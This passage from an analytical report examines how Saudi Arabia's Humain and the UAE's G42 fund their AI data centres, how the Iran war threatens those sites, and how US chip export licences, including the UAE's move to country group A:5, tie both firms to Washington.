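- **Blackstone**, the American private equity firm, has committed $3 billion through its data-centre company AirTrunk.
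- **The National Infrastructure Fund**, a Saudi state fund, agreed in November 2026 to provide $667 million, under a January framework of up to $1.2 billion for the first 250 MW.
- **A new data-centre fund** would raise $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, but Humain is still looking for them.

These add up to about $8.8 billion, a quarter of the lower total, or $6.3 billion without the unfinished fund. PIF's own contributions would be additional. The infrastructure fund is an outsider only in a narrow sense, since its chairman is the Saudi economy minister. Amin told Martin that Humain had not reached 30–70 but that he was "getting close to it".

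Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal had doubts about a 2029 date for a share listing, but told Hancock that a listing would bring in permanent capital and audited accounts, which would make borrowing cheaper. Lenders will want customers before a listing. Amin said they first ask about the offtaker, the customer who commits in advance to buy a data centre's capacity, and he gave this as his reason for not building faster.

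In early September, Bloomberg reported that G42 was also considering raising billions of dollars from outside investors, possibly by selling a majority stake to American companies.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, strikes hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. In July, Iran said it had aimed missiles at two Amazon sites in Bahrain, and satellite images showed damage to both. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September.

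Iran has also threatened G42's main project directly. In April, its armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target and showing a map of the site. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war.

The UAE is rethinking the campus, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four people with knowledge of the plans said the ten-square-mile site would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The first 1 GW should go ahead at the current site, with some added protection. G42 said work was going as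 planned and that it was keeping the details under review. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or schedule. If the changes slow the later stages, the UAE would lose some of the speed that Carnegie found valuable.

Humain says its timetable is unchanged. The damaged Amazon sites were in the UAE and Bahrain, and Humain's projects are already split between Riyadh and the Red Sea coast, where Neom is well over 1,000 kilometres from Iran. But its planned 6 GW campus would put more capacity in one place than the 5 GW site the UAE is considering breaking up.

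Foreign partners may matter more than physical damage. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Al-Eqtisadiah, says that Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, expects Western hyperscalers to spread their data centres more widely. He warned that without their long-term commitments and clarity on American rules, the Gulf's large projects could end up as expensive property with no servers inside. An adviser to data-centre operators said in the same report that local investors were undeterred, while foreign ones were split between continuing and waiting.

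OpenAI has scaled back its plans for Stargate sites in other countries, though it says it is making good progress in the UAE, and Khazna reports no fall in demand. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon has promised up to 50 MW of AI capacity by 2028, and Microsoft said its new group of data centres in the east of the kingdom would open to customers in November 2026. Microsoft's centres would count towards Saudi Arabia's national total even if Humain had no part in them.

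## Siding with the United States

Humain plans to reach third place mostly with American chips, so Amin has to keep Washington willing to sell them.

### The promise about Huawei

In October 2025, while Humain was waiting for permission to import Nvidia's most advanced chips, Amin said he was confident that the company would get it because he had given American officials detailed guarantees. One was that Humain would not buy equipment from Huawei, his former employer, which makes AI chips as well as telecoms gear. "In our case, I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

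In Speak AI's transcript of *All-In*, Amin says he had asked to launch Humain just before Trump's visit to show its alignment with the United States. He wanted that alignment because American companies lead in semiconductors and he did not want Saudi Arabia to miss out. He also said Humain had chosen software partners to manage the tenants on its machines and secure its servers because it wanted Washington to see it as a trusted supplier.

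Amin's best example was Groq, whose chips he got approval to install in 2024 after a wait of a few months. Groq runs the service itself, checks customers under American rules and shares the revenue. The customer checks address a risk that a ban on Huawei equipment does not, since a Chinese company can rent computing power over the internet without importing any chips.

David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast who was then Trump's adviser on AI, warned that Gulf buyers would turn to China. He said every country that could afford data centres would have them and fill them with either American technology or Huawei's. He conceded that Chinese chips were not as good, but expected China to make millions of them the following year.

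Amin did not repeat the warning, and it is hard to reconcile with his pledge that Humain will never buy from Huawei. If Humain keeps that pledge, refusing it American chips would leave it short of chips rather than push it towards China. The warning and the pledge are compatible only if the pledge would lapse once Washington stopped selling.

G42 had already given up more than Humain, by removing Huawei equipment it was using and accepting Microsoft's audits. Humain was a new company with less to remove, and it already wanted American chips. Its pledge, as Bloomberg reported it, also covers only equipment from one Chinese supplier.

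### Chip licences since May 2025

In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued that January. Older restrictions still required exporters to get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before sending advanced chips to Saudi Arabia or the UAE. Both were in country group D:4, which BIS uses for missile-technology concerns.

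Microsoft, an American company, obtained a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE in early November 2025, two weeks before its main local partner, G42, had one, according to Newsio (2025). Bloomberg's *MBS's Pivot to AI Hinges on Trump Deal to Import US Chips* (2025) reported that Amin was due at the White House in the week of 18 November to argue for access to US chips. On 19 November the Commerce Department approved sales to both Humain and G42, allowing each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

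At two kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips need about 70 MW. That is a seventh of the 500 MW that Humain had announced with Nvidia, and about a third of the first stage of Stargate UAE. G42 (2025) described the approval as a transition "from planning to deployment", which was a fair description of a first stage.

The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS monitors, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. People who discussed the approvals with Hawkins for *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* would not describe the specific security conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether the Huawei pledge is a legal condition of the licence or only Amin's word.

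Humain may already need more chips than this approval allows. Its first Nvidia order was for 18,000 chips, and the expansion it announced in October 2026 covers about 27,000. If all of them count towards the limit, Humain is about 10,000 over. BIS does not normally publish individual licences, so Humain may have other licences.

Licensing also takes time, which weakens Amin's sales pitch about speed. He said on *All-In* that Aramco had once needed nine months to get AI equipment running, from the purchase order through export controls to installation. Humain waited six months after Trump's visit for its approval. Such delays could use up a third to a half of the 18 months he says the Saudi grid saves.

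### The UAE's move to A:5

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department took the UAE out of D:4 and put it in A:5, a country group whose members face fewer licence requirements. Most A:5 countries can buy advanced chips without a licence. The UAE's version is narrower, as the text in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) makes clear. BIS kept the licence requirement for chips and exempted only certain recipients:

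- **UAE government agencies**, but not state-owned companies.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- **G42 and its cloud company Core42**, until 6 April 2027.

G42 can buy AI chips and servers under this exemption, with no stated limit on the number. The American companies also get easier access to items such as thermal imaging cameras, which data centres use for security, but G42 does not. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs objected to press reports that the UAE could now buy such technology without a licence, because BIS still has to approve each recipient by name. Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

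G42's exemption expires in April unless BIS decides otherwise. If G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their approved status, though missing the deadline would not amount to a ban. The rule does not define a US company, so it is unclear whether American shareholders would be enough or G42 would also have to move its headquarters.

BIS's reasons for the upgrade went well beyond AI. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), it cited the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American-Israeli campaign against Iran. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy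 towards Iran. Humain can promise good security, but it can't provide such a military partnership.

Saudi Arabia did not have A:5 status in September 2026, according to Hancock, and no upgrade had followed by early December. The lack of this status also affects Humain's American customers. xAI can receive chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but the 500 MW it plans with Humain would still need licensed chips. Even A:5 status for Saudi Arabia might not free Humain from licensing, because the UAE's exemptions go to named companies.

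Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in a unit of chip performance, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100s. Even a data centre of a few megawatts could exceed that. Both Humain and G42 will have to know who ultimately owns their customers.

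The rule also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion, meaning that chips or their use pass to someone Washington has not approved. No Gulf state is on the list. But countries that tolerate evasion could lose their status in the export system, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), so the UAE's upgrade is reversible.

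### American owners

Five days after the UAE's upgrade, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. By September, executives had held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Hancock.

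Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that both companies are seeking capital partly because of export controls. "Outside capital and a possible American majority are how they keep this valuable access," he said. He thinks Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington".

Amin is probably right about G42, which has a dated legal reason to become American. The evidence for Humain is much weaker. Two months after his remarks, Aramco bought a stake in Humain, leaving PIF and Aramco as its only owners. The outside funding Amin wants includes loans, which do not change who owns a company, and Blackstone's money is going into data centres. The planned New York listing could bring in American shareholders, but they could hold a majority only if the Saudi state gave up control.

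Emirati leaders face the same choice sooner. If G42 becomes American, it keeps its supply of chips, but the UAE's main AI company would answer to foreign owners even though its cloud business sells sovereign AI.

### A "Switzerland" for open models

Amin takes a different position on models than on chips. In September 2026 he told Martin that Humain wanted to be a marketplace: "think of it as a Switzerland for open models". The comparison with a neutral country suggests that Humain will offer models from rival powers, though its chips come from only one of them.

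Amin named two partners, Reflection AI and Mistral. Reflection AI, an American company, is helping Humain's researchers improve Allam, which Amin hopes to turn into a frontier model. He called the agreement with Mistral, a French company, a big announcement but gave no details. Humain has also reportedly built a platform on M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. This does not break Amin's promise about Huawei, since M3 is software and comes from another company.

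Martin asked what sovereign AI meant for Humain now that the United States had "temporarily cut people off from access to some of the models". Neither he nor Amin said which models or who had lost access. Amin answered that open-weight models would "guarantee sovereignty" in the short term. Once Humain has a copy of a model's parameters, it can keep running the model even if the developer withdraws it.

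Peng Xiao agrees about open models. When G42 joined an industry alliance started by Nvidia, he said, "Frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Nvidia has its own reason to encourage open models, because customers need chips to run them.

### What Washington could withdraw

Models from several countries can run on American chips. Whether the resulting system is sovereign depends on what Humain could still do if relations with Washington went bad.

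| What Humain uses | What Washington could do | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| New American chips | Refuse or delay licences | Expansion stalls, unless Humain drops its promise about Huawei |
| American chips already installed | Restrict who may use them, or stop repairs and software updates | Services continue for a time, with fewer customers |
| Closed American models, which run on the developer's own servers | Make the developer cut off foreign users | Access ends at once |
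| Help from Reflection AI | Restrict the company's work abroad | Allam improves more slowly |
| Open-weight models already downloaded | Very little directly | The models still run, but fall behind newer ones |

Open models protect Humain against losing access to a model, but not against losing access to chips. If the United States cut off chip supplies, most of the damage would come gradually, as the installed chips aged and competitors bought better ones. Saudi Arabia might have a few years to negotiate or find another supplier. But the cut-off would probably end any chance of third place, since the world's total computing capacity would keep growing.

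Washington could also use the chips to influence which models Humain offers, for example by requiring it to drop Chinese ones as a condition of future licences. There is no public sign of such a condition. The November 2026 rule covers providing computing power to Chinese companies, so Humain's use of a model that MiniMax has already published seems to fall outside it. Renting MiniMax enough chips to train the next version would need a licence. But the Commerce Department said in 2025 that it wanted to export the whole "American AI technology stack", and a Chinese model running on Nvidia chips includes only part of that stack.

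Humain can thus fairly be called "sovereign" over the models it has downloaded, but the word poorly describes the company as a whole, which needs a foreign government's permission to grow.

### The dispute over exports to the Gulf

Supporters of the sales expect Gulf states that build on American chips to stay with American suppliers and spread the technology further. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called the November 2025 approvals a core part of Trump's "Compute Diplomacy" and argued that they would draw emerging markets towards American rather than Chinese systems. Amin's plans fit this argument, since nearly all the customers of his Groq service were outside Saudi Arabia.

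The argument is strongest if Huawei could supply the Gulf. Sacks had some evidence that Chinese production was rising, but China wants those chips for itself. Amin's eagerness for Nvidia chips also suggests he doesn't regard Huawei's as an equal substitute. If Huawei is a poor alternative, Washington can ask for more in return for each licence without losing the customer.

Janet Egan worried in 2025 that Washington would give up this leverage for too little in return, and the terms that followed partly address that concern. Humain's first approval was small, G42's exemption has an expiry date, and the UAE has had to promise investment in the United States. But no expiry date applies to the eight American companies in the UAE, and every large campus they build there will make a later cut-off more harmful to the United States as well.

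Diversion is the critics' most immediate concern. Amin's arrangement with Groq is a reasonable safeguard against remote use by Chinese companies, because an American company does the checking. Humain's own cloud has no such outside check, and the conditions that might make up for this are secret. None of this is evidence that either company has diverted chips, but the secrecy means the public has to trust BIS's monitoring.

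US approvals of chip sales to China complicate the argument. In November 2026, Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported approvals for about 13 times as many chips as the 70,000 for Humain and G42 combined. The chips may differ in power, so the gap in computing capacity could be smaller. Still, it is hard to justify strict limits on the Gulf mainly by the danger of leaks to China while approving direct sales on that scale, though a critic can consistently oppose sales to both.

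Some of the criticism concerns Trump's family. BIS promised in July to "favorably review" licence applications involving Sheikh Tahnoon's fund MGX. The fund had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company with ties to the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the risks to national security, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The payment gives outsiders a reason to doubt that security was the only consideration, though it does not prove that MGX bought favourable treatment.

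American companies could also come to depend on the Gulf. Once OpenAI is running in Abu Dhabi and xAI in Saudi Arabia, both will rely on states that have great influence over their land and electricity. The United States can stop new chip shipments, but it cannot easily move a working data centre out of the Gulf.
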